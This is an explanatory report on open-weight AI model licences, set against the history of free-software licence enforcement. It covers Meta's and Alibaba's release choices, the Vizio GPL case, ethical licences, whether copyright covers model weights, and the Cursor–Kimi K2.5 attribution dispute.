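Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay with it that warned against leaving advanced AI under the control of a few companies or governments. He also promised developers access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

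Three weeks later, Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Muse Spark Open appears to be the release Meta had promised. It came out three days after Meta introduced a more capable series in *Muse Wonder* (2026).

The terms also became stricter as the models became stronger. Muse Glimmer has a permissive licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the larger model's licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free. By late 2026, Meta and Alibaba were each deciding model by model how open to be. Both still publish useful weights, but a business can't assume they will publish the successor to the model it uses.

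### Whether a developer can take back a licence

Downloaded weights stay on the user's disk, but the user needs permission to keep using them. Apache 2.0 grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence, so users of Muse Glimmer are unlikely to lose that permission. Llama's licence is less clear. Tan and colleagues say it has "explicit revocability", which suggests that Meta could cancel it at any time.

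Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets Meta end the licence of a user who breaches any of the agreement's terms. The licence also ends if the user files a lawsuit claiming that Llama or its output infringes the user's own intellectual property. When the agreement ends, the user has to delete the model and stop using it.

The Llama licence agreement gives Meta no right to cancel the licence of a user who keeps to the terms, and it runs until someone ends it on the stated grounds. The grant lacks the word "irrevocable", so a lawyer could argue that Meta may revoke it, but the clause on duration favours the user. An accidental breach is a more realistic danger. For instance, a company that distributes a Llama product without displaying "Built with Llama" gives Meta grounds to terminate.

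Some other developers keep more control. Nvidia's licence for its open models is "perpetual" but revocable in circumstances set out in the agreement. Nvidia may also update the terms to comply with laws and regulations, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model and anything they have made from it. A business that has spent a year fine-tuning such a model could therefore face new terms even if it has done nothing wrong.

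### Who could continue a line of models

If Alibaba never published another Max model, someone could fork Qwen3.8-Max by training it further, and the result would be a real continuation. But the users with the most to lose are firms with products built on the model, and few of them could pay for that much training. DeepSeek's relatively small step from V3 to V3.1 probably cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and $1.6 million in computing alone, and Qwen3.8-Max uses more than twice as many weights for each token as those models do.

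Amazon needed only seven regular contributors of its own in OpenSearch's first year, but the organisations that can afford to maintain model weights are mostly cloud companies, governments and rival AI developers. A rival usually has its own model and little reason to maintain a competitor's.

Users also have less reason to want a fork. Valkey, a fork of Redis, accepts the same commands as Redis, so a website can switch to it without changing its code. Most programs that use a language model send it ordinary text, which another developer's model can also read. If a developer stops releasing models, its users will usually look for a different open model before trying to extend the old one. The supply of open models then depends on other companies, or on projects with no product to sell.

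### How open model projects organise and pay for their work

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. They started from the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, then added community projects that this method had missed. They found five ways of organising the work:

- **One company**, as with Llama and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Staff make the decisions, and outsiders mostly build on the finished model.
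- **One research institute**, as with Olmo and with SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The institute is in charge but relies heavily on partners and donors.
- **Several institutions with a shared grant.** Ten German organisations built the OpenGPT-X project's models this way, and the grant agreement gave each of them its tasks.
- **A non-profit with volunteers.** EleutherAI made Pythia, and the SpeakLeash Foundation made a Polish model called Bielik.
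- **A company with volunteers.** BLOOM is the main example, with Hugging Face as the coordinator.

Volunteers contribute a lot to some of these projects, but seldom to the training itself. SpeakLeash has about 100 active members on Discord and more than 3,500 who mostly read. They helped collect data and gave over 60,000 answers to surveys about offensive text. A small internal team did most of the training, and one of its members told the researchers that Poland probably has few other people with the necessary skills. EleutherAI's training software is open to outside contributions but gets few, for much the same reason.

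The Linux kernel also has a small group in charge, but a newcomer can write a patch on a laptop and have it in the next release. Volunteers on a model can contribute data or testing, but they have to wait for others to train it.

Every project has to find computing power. Some got it from public supercomputing centres, which benefit too because a large training run is a good test of a new machine. The Polish centre Cyfronet provided the computers for Bielik, and German taxpayers paid for the 800,000 chip-hours used to train Teuken-7B, OpenGPT-X's model for the European Union's 24 official languages. Cloud companies sometimes donate computing to researchers, often on condition that they publish their results.

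The researchers chose the projects for variety, so the interviews are better evidence of how such projects work than of how common each kind is. One of the researchers works at Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another.

### BLOOM, Olmo, Apertus and Marin

Four projects illustrate what people can build without a company that sells access to the model.

| Model | Who built it | Who paid | Later work |
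| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM, 2022 | BigScience, a group of more than 1,000 researchers | French research agencies gave computing worth about €3 million | A fine-tuned version, but no successor of similar size |
| Olmo, since 2024 | Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle | The estate of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, with later support from the US government and Nvidia | Olmo 3 in November 2025 |
| Apertus, 2025 | Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre | Swiss public money | The developers planned regular updates and specialised versions |
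| Marin, since 2025 | A group led from Stanford University | Google donated most of the computing | A model with 32 billion weights in late 2025 |

BigScience, a research workshop that included people from about 250 organisations, trained BLOOM over 117 days on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face used what it learned from the project to improve its own software. But the workshop had a planned end, and when it finished, no permanent team remained to train a second model.

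Ai2 has lasted longer because it has staff and steady funding. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million in cash and equipment for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Ai2 put the computing cost of its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip. That figure excludes salaries and failed experiments.

Apertus is the most purely public of the four. Its developers trained the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 million chip-hours. They excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training, and published the weights under Apache 2.0. By the usual rule of thumb, they used nearly twice as much computing as DeepSeek did to pretrain V3, but Apertus scored far below V3 on most general tests. This is partly because V3's design uses computing more efficiently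 and companies spend more on refining a model after pretraining. A government that wants a competitive model therefore has to fund an experienced team for years, as well as buy it time on a supercomputer.

Marin's methods are the closest to those of free software. People propose experiments on GitHub, others review the code, and everyone can watch the training run, including the mistakes. Linåker and colleagues call this an "open lab". But the group still depends on Google's chips, which Google could withdraw, much as Meta can withhold a model.

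None of these projects has been nearly as popular as corporate models. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025 and found 6 million for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for a 7-billion-weight Olmo model. Automated downloads inflate such figures, but they are unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference between the Llama and Olmo models, which are similar in size.

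### The case for public funding

Tan and colleagues see these numbers as a reason to spend public money. The strongest and most popular open models come from wealthy companies, and each company can stop releasing models or tighten its terms. They want governments, universities and non-profits to provide models the public can rely on, and they want public money for the work after pretraining, including refining models, running them and collecting user feedback. France and Switzerland have already shown that a state can pay for the training run itself.

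One objection is that companies already provide good models cheaply or for free, and that many firms will host an open one. Tan and colleagues reply that access today doesn't guarantee access next year, and that users have no say in what the companies do. Meta's decisions in 2026 support the first point. The objection still has some force, because cheap hosting has continued even though some developers have changed course.

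Another objection is that public bodies are slow and waste money. Tan and colleagues cite GPS and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as counterexamples, but neither had to keep up with competitors releasing a better product every few months. GPT-SW3, a publicly supported model for Swedish and other Nordic languages, is a closer precedent. Its developers began work before ChatGPT came out, and commercial models have since become much better at those languages. Public projects will probably do best where the market is too small to interest a large company, or where researchers need the training data as well as the weights.

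Tan and colleagues also recognise that public spending could help the companies it is meant to counterbalance. If a government pays to run open models, Meta's models become more useful at no cost to Meta. The spending may still be worthwhile, but the government would be paying for access to a model without gaining any control over the next one. Three of the four authors list affiliations with bodies that work on public AI or digital governance, so their enthusiasm for public institutions is unsurprising.

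### Whether rival companies can replace a lost supplier

The best argument against public funding is that rivals have so far filled every gap in open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Stan, citing Alibaba's own charts, reports that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Users who wanted an open model better than Qwen3.8-Max at command-line work already had one in Kimi K3.1.

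The projects that Linåker and colleagues studied have switched model suppliers. Typhoon, a family of Thai models, started from Mistral's weights and later used Meta's, Alibaba's and Google's. The SEA-LION team trained its first model itself, then built later versions on Llama and Google's Gemma. Both teams used whichever base model suited them and kept their data and their knowledge of the language, which are hard to replace.

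Replacing a model works better for some users than for others. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told the researchers that he couldn't get a Llama licence because he was in mainland China. Some Western firms have customers who won't accept a Chinese model, which leaves those firms fewer to choose from, although Meta, Mistral and Amazon all published large models between October and December 2026.

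Rival releases also offer little protection against a change that affects all the companies at once. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis tightened their licences over three years in response to similar pressures. AI developers share pressures too, as training gets more expensive, investors want revenue, and governments worry about what strong models can do. If several developers stopped publishing within a few months, the remaining ones would have less competition and so less reason to stay open.

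Publicly funded models make more sense as insurance against a company changing its terms or stopping its releases than as competitors to Kimi or Qwen. They don't need to be the best available, but somebody has to keep together a team that knows how to train the next one. BigScience's contributors scattered after BLOOM, and some took its code and methods to Mistral and Cohere.

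## Who has enforced free-software licences, and what did it achieve?

When Redis and HashiCorp tightened their licences, competitors respected the new terms and forked the older code. Many makers of routers, phones and televisions have ignored the much milder terms of copyleft licences. Their customers rarely notice, and few people have had both the legal right and the inclination to complain.

### How copyleft works in law

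Copyright law bars people from copying, changing or distributing a program without the copyright holder's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission on certain conditions. For example, a phone maker that puts a GPL-licensed calendar in its phones has to supply the source code or a written offer to provide it.

A phone maker that ships a free-software calendar program without meeting the licence's conditions is distributing it without permission. The copyright holder can ask a court to stop the sales and award damages. The phone maker can't defend itself by saying it never agreed to the licence, because nothing else allowed it to copy the program. The conditions don't apply to people who only run the program. Under version 2 of the GPL (GPLv2), which covers the Linux kernel, a breach ends the distributor's rights automatically.

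Normally only a copyright holder can bring a copyright claim over a breach of a free-software licence, so a customer who asks for the source code and doesn't get it has no claim under copyright law. Copyright holders have little to gain from suing. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), a California judge said in 2023 that they would bear all the costs of enforcing the source code terms "with no real benefit themselves".

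Enforcement is even harder when many people own the code. Thousands of people own parts of the Linux kernel, and each can sue only over their own code. Christoph Hellwig, a kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015. He lost because he hadn't shown the court exactly which code in VMware's product was his. The Free Software Foundation avoids this problem for many of its programs by asking contributors to transfer their copyright to it.

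### The early court cases

Courts have generally upheld free-software licences when a copyright holder could prove ownership and a breach.

| Case | Who sued | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welte v. Sitecom, Munich, 2004 | A developer of Linux's firewall | The court barred Sitecom from distributing the software in breach of the GPL |
| BusyBox suits, New York, from 2007 | BusyBox developers, later joined by the Software Freedom Conservancy | Mostly settlements |
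| Jacobsen v. Katzer, US appeals court, 2008 | A developer of model railway software | The court held that breaking an open-source licence can infringe copyright |
| Entr'ouvert v. Orange, Paris, 2024 | A small French software company | Orange had to pay more than €500,000 |

In Jacobsen v. Katzer, an American appeals court held that breaking the terms of a free-software licence can infringe copyright. Robert Jacobsen had helped write free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied files from it into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. The trial court treated this as a breach of contract, which would probably have left Jacobsen with very little in damages because he gave the software away for free. The appeals court instead read the terms as conditions on the permission to copy, partly because the licence allowed copying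 "provided that" the user met them. Katzer later settled for $100,000.

FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) recounts the first American suit over the GPL, brought in 2007 against Monsoon Multimedia over its use of BusyBox. BusyBox is a set of small command-line tools found in many routers and televisions. Monsoon settled within weeks, and suits against about twenty other companies followed. The settlements typically required a company to publish its source code, appoint someone to oversee compliance and pay an undisclosed sum. One defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 the court awarded $90,000 in damages plus legal costs.

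Rob Landley, one of the first two plaintiffs, came to regret the suits. He said they hadn't added a single line of code to BusyBox. He later developed a permissively licensed replacement, Toybox, which Google adopted for Android. The Conservancy points to SamyGO, a project that used source code released by Samsung, one of the defendants, to build alternative software for Samsung televisions. Both views can be right, since copyleft was meant to help the people who own a product as well as those who wrote its software.

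### A lawsuit from a customer

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York charity that supports free-software projects, sued the television maker Vizio as one of its customers. According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all earlier American suits over GPLv2.

A Conservancy employee bought a Vizio television in March 2018. It ran Linux and other GPL-licensed programs but came with no source code. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gives the Conservancy's account of what followed. The Conservancy wrote to Vizio in August 2018, and over the next year Vizio sent six versions of the code, describing each as complete. None would fully compile into a working program. The Conservancy answered each version with a detailed report, but Vizio stopped replying in January 2020. In July 2021 the Conservancy bought three more models, found no source code with any of them, and sued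 in a California state court that October.

Software Freedom Conservancy seeks the source code and no money in its suit against Vizio, according to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*. It wanted to build a television system that doesn't track what people watch. Tracking matters a great deal to Vizio, which in 2022 made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data, compared with $15 million from hardware.

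The Conservancy's main argument is that television buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL. If Ann pays a builder to repair her neighbour's wall and the builder doesn't do it, the neighbour may be able to sue, because the contract was meant to help the neighbour. Here the contract would be between Vizio and Linux's developers, and the buyer would be in the neighbour's position. The argument requires the GPL to be a contract as well as a permission. Mitchell (2021), in *SFC v Vizio Complaint*, explains that the Conservancy presents the GPL as an ordinary exchange, in which a company gets to use the code and owes something in return.

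Vizio replied that only copyright law applied, so only copyright holders could sue, and it moved the case to a federal court. In May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the claim rested on an additional promise in the GPL.

She also called the duty to supply source code a promise enforceable only through contract law. That is hard to reconcile with Jacobsen v. Katzer, since GPLv2 introduces the duty with the same words, "provided that", as the licence in that case. If other courts adopted her view, authors might lose their strongest claim, although customers would gain one. But her order decided only which court should hear the case, so authors have little reason to worry yet.

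Back in the state court, Vizio quoted earlier statements by the Free Software Foundation and Bradley Kuhn of the Conservancy that only copyright holders could enforce the GPL. The statements embarrassed the Conservancy, but in December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal refused to end the case. She found nothing in the licence that ruled out claims by customers, and thought customers could be sure of getting source code only if they could sue for it.

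### The December 2025 ruling on modified software

On 23 December 2025, Vizio won a narrower point. GPLv2 requires a company to provide "the scripts used to control compilation and installation" of the program, but Leal agreed with Vizio that the licences don't oblige the company to let owners install modified software on their televisions and keep everything working. Under Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), people must still be able to obtain the code, change it and use it elsewhere.

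In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the charity Software Freedom Conservancy says it never asked for Vizio's own television application to keep working after an owner replaces the Linux software. It argues that the owner should get the installation scripts even if the application stops working. Its position in court had been easy to misread. In a written answer to Vizio, it had asked for files that would let a skilled person install the program on the same device with "all features of the original program" retained. "The original program" could mean just the GPL-licensed part, but the judge reasonably took the answer to raise the question that Vizio wanted settled.

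Outsiders also disagree about how far the ruling goes. heise online's *TV Software* reports a dispute even over what the two sides had asked the court to decide. *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, by the law firm Baker Botts, reads the ruling broadly and advises device makers that GPLv2 doesn't require them to allow modified software at all. Linus Torvalds welcomed the decision, saying that GPLv2 is about making code available, not controlling hardware, but said Vizio had been wrong to withhold its source code. Version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, does require makers of many consumer devices to supply installation information, but the Linux kernel has stayed on version 2.

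### The February 2026 order and the delayed trial

The Conservancy also argued that it had a direct contract with Vizio, a claim that didn't depend on the rights of third parties. A menu on Vizio's televisions offered source code on request, and the Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy had raised this claim too late, shortly before trial.

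In early December 2025, Leal tentatively sided with the Conservancy on whether Vizio owed it the code, but her order of 17 February 2026 left both arguments for a jury. Baker Botts reports that she found the rights of third parties unsettled, partly because the evidence about the licence's purpose was in dispute. The two sides also disagreed about when the employee had made the request and on whose behalf. To win, the Conservancy has to prove that there was a contract, that Vizio broke it and that the breach did harm. Harm may be difficult to prove for an organisation that isn't asking for money, although a court can order a company to hand over code.

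The trial was due to start on 12 January 2026. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) explains that it was postponed because an older case needed more time before the same judge. The court then chose 10 August, but it is unclear whether the trial began that day. The Software Freedom Conservancy's page on the case, last updated on 27 February, gives the trial date only as "late 2026". The charity's blog listed no post about a trial or a verdict by early November, so the trial may well have been delayed again.

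More than eight years after buying the first television, the Conservancy is probably still waiting for a verdict. A win could matter well beyond Vizio, because televisions from LG, Samsung and Roku also run on Linux, and millions of buyers would have grounds to ask for the code. But a California jury's verdict wouldn't bind other courts, and an appeal could take years.

A customer has already had some success in Germany, suing the Berlin router maker AVM with funding from the Software Freedom Conservancy. The Conservancy announced in *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) that AVM had chosen not to appeal and that owners could now repair and reinstall the software.

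### Letters, publicity and names

Most disputes never become lawsuits. Advocacy groups often settle them privately with the company, according to the National Law Review. Eben Moglen, the Free Software Foundation's lawyer, wrote in 2001 that he dealt with dozens of violations a year and had never needed to go to court. He asked companies to comply and didn't insist on damages. Most complied, presumably because publishing some code was less trouble than a lawsuit and a quarrel with programmers.

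The best-known success began in 2003, when programmers complained on the Linux kernel's mailing list that a popular Linksys router ran Linux but came without the source code the GPL required. The news spread, and the Free Software Foundation negotiated with Cisco, which owned Linksys. Cisco released the code, and volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a system that now runs on many makes of router. The Conservancy has also used publicity alongside its lawsuit against Vizio. LWN, a news site about Linux, noted that the complaint came with a press kit meant partly to teach television owners about their rights.

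Siobhán O'Mahony, who studies organisations, interviewed contributors to several free-software projects for "Guarding the commons" (2003) and found that they still cared what happened to the code they gave away. They watched for misuse, discussed it on mailing lists and pressed companies to comply with the licences. Projects also set up non-profit corporations to hold their property, and registered trademarks to stop others selling poor or misleading versions under the same name.

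Trademarks can be useful even when a licence allows copying. In 2006, Mozilla told the Debian project that it couldn't call its modified browser Firefox unless Mozilla approved the changes. Debian shipped it as Iceweasel for the next ten years. The code remained free throughout, and Mozilla kept the Firefox name off the unapproved version without a lawsuit.

Kernel developers can also refuse to cooperate. Some of the kernel's internal functions are available only to add-on modules that declare a GPL-compatible licence. If a user loads a proprietary module, the kernel marks itself as "tainted", and developers may ignore any bug reports that follow. This puts companies that keep their modules closed at a disadvantage, because their customers get less help from the people who know the kernel best.

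### The community's rules for enforcers

Enforcement can be abusive. Patrick McHardy, a former leader of the project that develops Linux's firewall, used the German courts to demand money from companies that had broken the GPL. He typically raised a small violation first, got the company to sign an agreement with penalties for future breaches, and then came back with another violation. He reportedly approached at least fifty companies. His colleagues suspended him from the project's core team in 2016.

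The Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation had published enforcement principles the year before. These treat lawsuits as a last resort, put compliance ahead of money, and suggest starting confidentially so that a company can fix a mistake without embarrassment. In 2017, many kernel developers went further and promised that a company breaking the licence for the first time would get its rights back if it fixed the violation within 30 days of a notice. Red Hat, Google, IBM and Facebook soon made a similar promise for their own GPLv2 code.

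These promises resemble the graduated penalties on Ostrom's list. They made companies less afraid of using Linux, but also removed some of the pressure to comply before anyone complains, because a company that expects a polite letter and a month to respond can reasonably delay complying.

### How often companies comply

Nobody has a reliable compliance rate, because private settlements go unreported and outsiders can't inspect most products. The available figures are limited, but they suggest that compliance is poor. In 2011 the software company OpenLogic examined 635 mobile apps and found 66 that contained code under the Apache licence or the GPL family, of which 71% failed to meet the licences' main requirements. Black Duck, which audits software for companies, reported in 2025 that 56% of the programs it examined in 2024 contained licence conflicts.

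Both companies sell licence checks, so they benefit from alarming numbers. A conflict in an audit isn't necessarily a breach, since the company may never have distributed the program. But audits also help enforce licences indirectly. Many take place because one company wants to buy another and doesn't want to inherit a legal problem, so a start-up that hopes to be bought has a reason to respect licences even if no author ever complains. A maker of cheap routers has much less reason to do so.

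Few organisations look for violations on behalf of the public. The Free Software Foundation mainly protects programs whose copyright it holds. The Conservancy acts for several projects and a group of kernel developers. The firewall developer Harald Welte founded gpl-violations.org in 2004, and it was most active in its first decade. In 2009, Kühn wrote that he was finding about one new company violating the GPL every day. A group with a few staff can't pursue that many cases, especially if each takes as much work as checking Vizio's six incomplete versions.

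Money also limits enforcement. The Conservancy raised about $275,000 in a summer appeal for its work on repair rights, and plans to spend part of it on a full-time litigation lawyer. Vizio, which Walmart has owned since 2024, can afford to litigate for much longer. A company that ignores the GPL therefore has a good chance of never being contacted about it, though the Conservancy may eventually contact one that is large and visible.

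### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some software authors have tried to use licences to prevent harm. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added a sentence to the permissive MIT licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." IBM's lawyers later asked for an exception, and Crockford joked that he had given IBM and its "minions" permission to use his software for evil.

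Software distributors had to take seriously the JSON licence's condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Debian wouldn't include code under the licence in its main collection, and the Apache Software Foundation told its projects in 2016 to stop using it. The Java JSON library's maintainers eventually replaced the licence with a public-domain dedication. There is no sign that the condition stopped anyone from doing harm, but it caused careful distributors a good deal of trouble.

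Coraline Ada Ehmke made a more detailed attempt in 2019, when programmers were protesting against American immigration authorities' use of their code. Her Hippocratic License forbids uses that violate human rights as the United Nations defines them. It was widely discussed, but few prominent projects adopted it. One of the better-known adopters was VCR, a testing library for the Ruby programming language. In 2018, the maintainers of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript programmers, had barred a list of companies that worked with the immigration authorities, but they reversed the change within days after other developers objected.

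The Open Source Initiative doesn't count any of these licences as open source, because its definition forbids discrimination against people, groups or fields of activity. A practical reason for this rule is that a Linux system contains thousands of programs, and if each author banned different uses, nobody could be sure what the whole system could be used for. People also disagree about which uses are harmful, so one author might ban weapons research while another bans use by abortion clinics.

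Supporters of ethical licences reply that authors shouldn't have to help people they believe are doing harm. They also argue that a restriction can work without a lawsuit, because company lawyers avoid legal risks. The history of the JSON licence supports the second argument, but the lawyers avoided the software whatever their employers planned to do with it. People who intend to break the law are much less likely to consult a lawyer about a licence.

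Use restrictions are also harder to enforce than sharing terms. The Conservancy could buy a television and look for the source code, but an outsider usually can't see what a company does with a program on its own computers. Even proof of a breach may not be enough to win a copyright claim. In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), one of the cases Vizio relied on, World of Warcraft players had used software that played for them, which the rules forbade. The appeals court held that they had broken a contract but hadn't infringed copyright, because the rule wasn't about copying or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner. An author who wants to stop a harmful use may likewise be left with only a contract claim over a free program.

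No court appears to have enforced the JSON or Hippocratic licences against a harmful use. If model licences follow the same pattern, developers will enforce attribution and sharing terms unevenly and mostly out of court, and will hardly enforce restrictions on use at all.

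## Who enforces the licences on model weights?

Software authors have seldom tried to control what people do with their code, and those who tried had little success. Developers of open weights try more often. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, for 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Ordinary software licences were more common, with 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 75 stated no licence.

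### What the main licences require

| Licence | Examples | What users must do | Limits on users or uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss | Keep the notices | None |
| OpenMDW | Arcee's Trinity, Poolside's Laguna 2.1 | Keep the licence and notices | None |
| Moonshot's modified MIT | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | Keep the notices; large products must show the model's name | None |
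| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 | Show "Built with Llama"; start the names of derivative models with "Llama" | No companies with over 700 million users without Meta's permission; a list of forbidden uses |
| OpenRAIL | StarCoder | Pass the use restrictions on to later users | A list of forbidden uses |

A company needs Meta's permission to use a version of Llama if it had more than 700 million monthly users on the day that version came out, and Meta can refuse. A start-up that passes the limit later doesn't need permission, so the limit affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals.

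Llama's terms also apply to derivative models, so people who work with several models must track several sets of rules. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists four different sets of terms for seven base models used in one set of experiments. Even within Qwen2.5, the version with 3 billion weights is for non-commercial use only, while the three larger ones have Apache 2.0 licences.

Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) let people use, change and share a model for free, except for listed purposes, which vary by licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compares 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, and sorts them into 22 kinds. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) gives OpenRAIL's share of Hugging Face's model pages as 0.54% in September 2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports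 a share of 12.1% for the wider family of RAIL licences, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The later figures probably exclude models with no licence, so the growth was smaller than it looks. Much of it presumably came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose OpenRAIL licence also covers its many derivative models.

The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a permissive licence that covers everything in a model release, including weights, code, documentation and data. Nvidia announced in May 2026 it would use version 1.1 for future releases in four model families. In August, the project's own count, OpenMDW (2026), listed 48 groups of releases under the licence from 12 publishers. The count was fairly strict, leaving out other people's copies and conversions. Nvidia published 30 of the 48, so adoption beyond Nvidia is still small.

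### Whether copyright covers weights

Licences for free software work because copying code without permission is illegal. It is unclear whether the same is true of weights.

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed this in Thaler v. Perlmutter, ruling that Stephen Thaler couldn't register copyright in a picture because he had listed a machine as its only author. Weights have a similar problem, because a training program calculates them and nobody chooses the individual numbers. The expense of training doesn't make them copyrightable, since the Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that hard work alone doesn't create copyright.

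A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. It could also compare weights to a compiled program. A machine produces the compiled version, but copyright covers it because a person wrote the source code. That argument is weaker for weights, because their closest equivalent to source code is the training data, and other people wrote most of that.

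Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights, but think it is less likely to cover them than code. Two European rulings from November 2025 dealt with whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. The High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, while a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Neither court decided whether a developer owns the copyright in its weights.

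In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), an Indiana Law Journal article, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued that copyright largely doesn't cover model weights or outputs, so a developer may have nothing to license. They also noted that people often break AI companies' terms, but that no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order.

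Without copyright, a developer must rely mainly on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Suppose someone clicks to accept Meta's terms on Hugging Face, downloads Llama and publishes a compressed copy. Meta may have a claim against that person, but it would struggle against a stranger who downloads the copy without accepting the terms. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Chae and colleagues point out that many model pages don't even mention the developer's use policy.

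Even a contract that both sides agreed to may fail, because federal copyright law can override contract claims that amount to copyright claims. In 2024 a California judge dismissed X's claims against the data company Bright Data partly on this ground. A promise to display a model's name may be less likely to be overridden than a ban on copying, since copyright includes no right to have a name displayed. A judge reasoned similarly when sending the Vizio case back to state court. Henderson and Lemley thought that bans on building competing models would be harder to enforce in court than bans on harmful uses.

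This uncertainty matters little to people who use models under permissive licences. If nobody owns the weights, users don't need permission. OpenMDW grants permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so users are covered whichever of these applies. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for developers who want to impose conditions.

### Takedown notices after the LLaMA leak

Meta relied on copyright in its model weights in March 2023. It had offered the first LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but within about a week someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice about a program that downloaded the leaked weights, and GitHub removed it the next day.

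These removals are weak evidence that Meta owned a copyright. American law protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove material after a copyright complaint, so they usually comply without deciding whether the complaint is correct. A developer can therefore get a page removed on a weak claim if nobody contests it. But the notices had no effect on the file-sharing network, and people kept sharing the weights. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download under its new community licence.

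### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its code editor, in March 2026. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added clause, which a user quoted in a complaint on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. Commercial products that use the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The newsletter Natural 20 reported that Cursor had annualised revenue of $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold.

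A developer called Fynn discovered the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that could read it, and found a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon did so again. By then Fynn's post was spreading widely, and it eventually got 2.6 million views.

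A Moonshot employee named Du publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting Kimi's licence, then deleted the post. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi and said it complied with the licence through its hosting partner, Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said the company should have named the base model from the start. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that described Cursor's access through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

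The published licence contains no exception for products that use a hosting partner. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* has the full text of the version for Kimi K2, and the naming rule is its only change to the MIT licence. If Cursor was exempt, the exemption must have come from a separate agreement, which Moonshot was free to make but neither company published. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* suggests that Du may not have known about an existing deal, or the companies may have made one after the complaints. The public statements fit either explanation.

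Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that Cursor chose it after internal tests. That gives Moonshot credit among researchers, but the clause requires the name to appear in the product.

The dispute resembles the one over Linksys routers in 2003, which also began when outsiders found the problem and publicised it. But Cursor's omission was harder to detect, because a router's owner can inspect its software, whereas customers can't see the servers that run Composer 2. Fynn found the evidence because Cursor had left "kimi" in the model's name and hadn't blocked the inspection.

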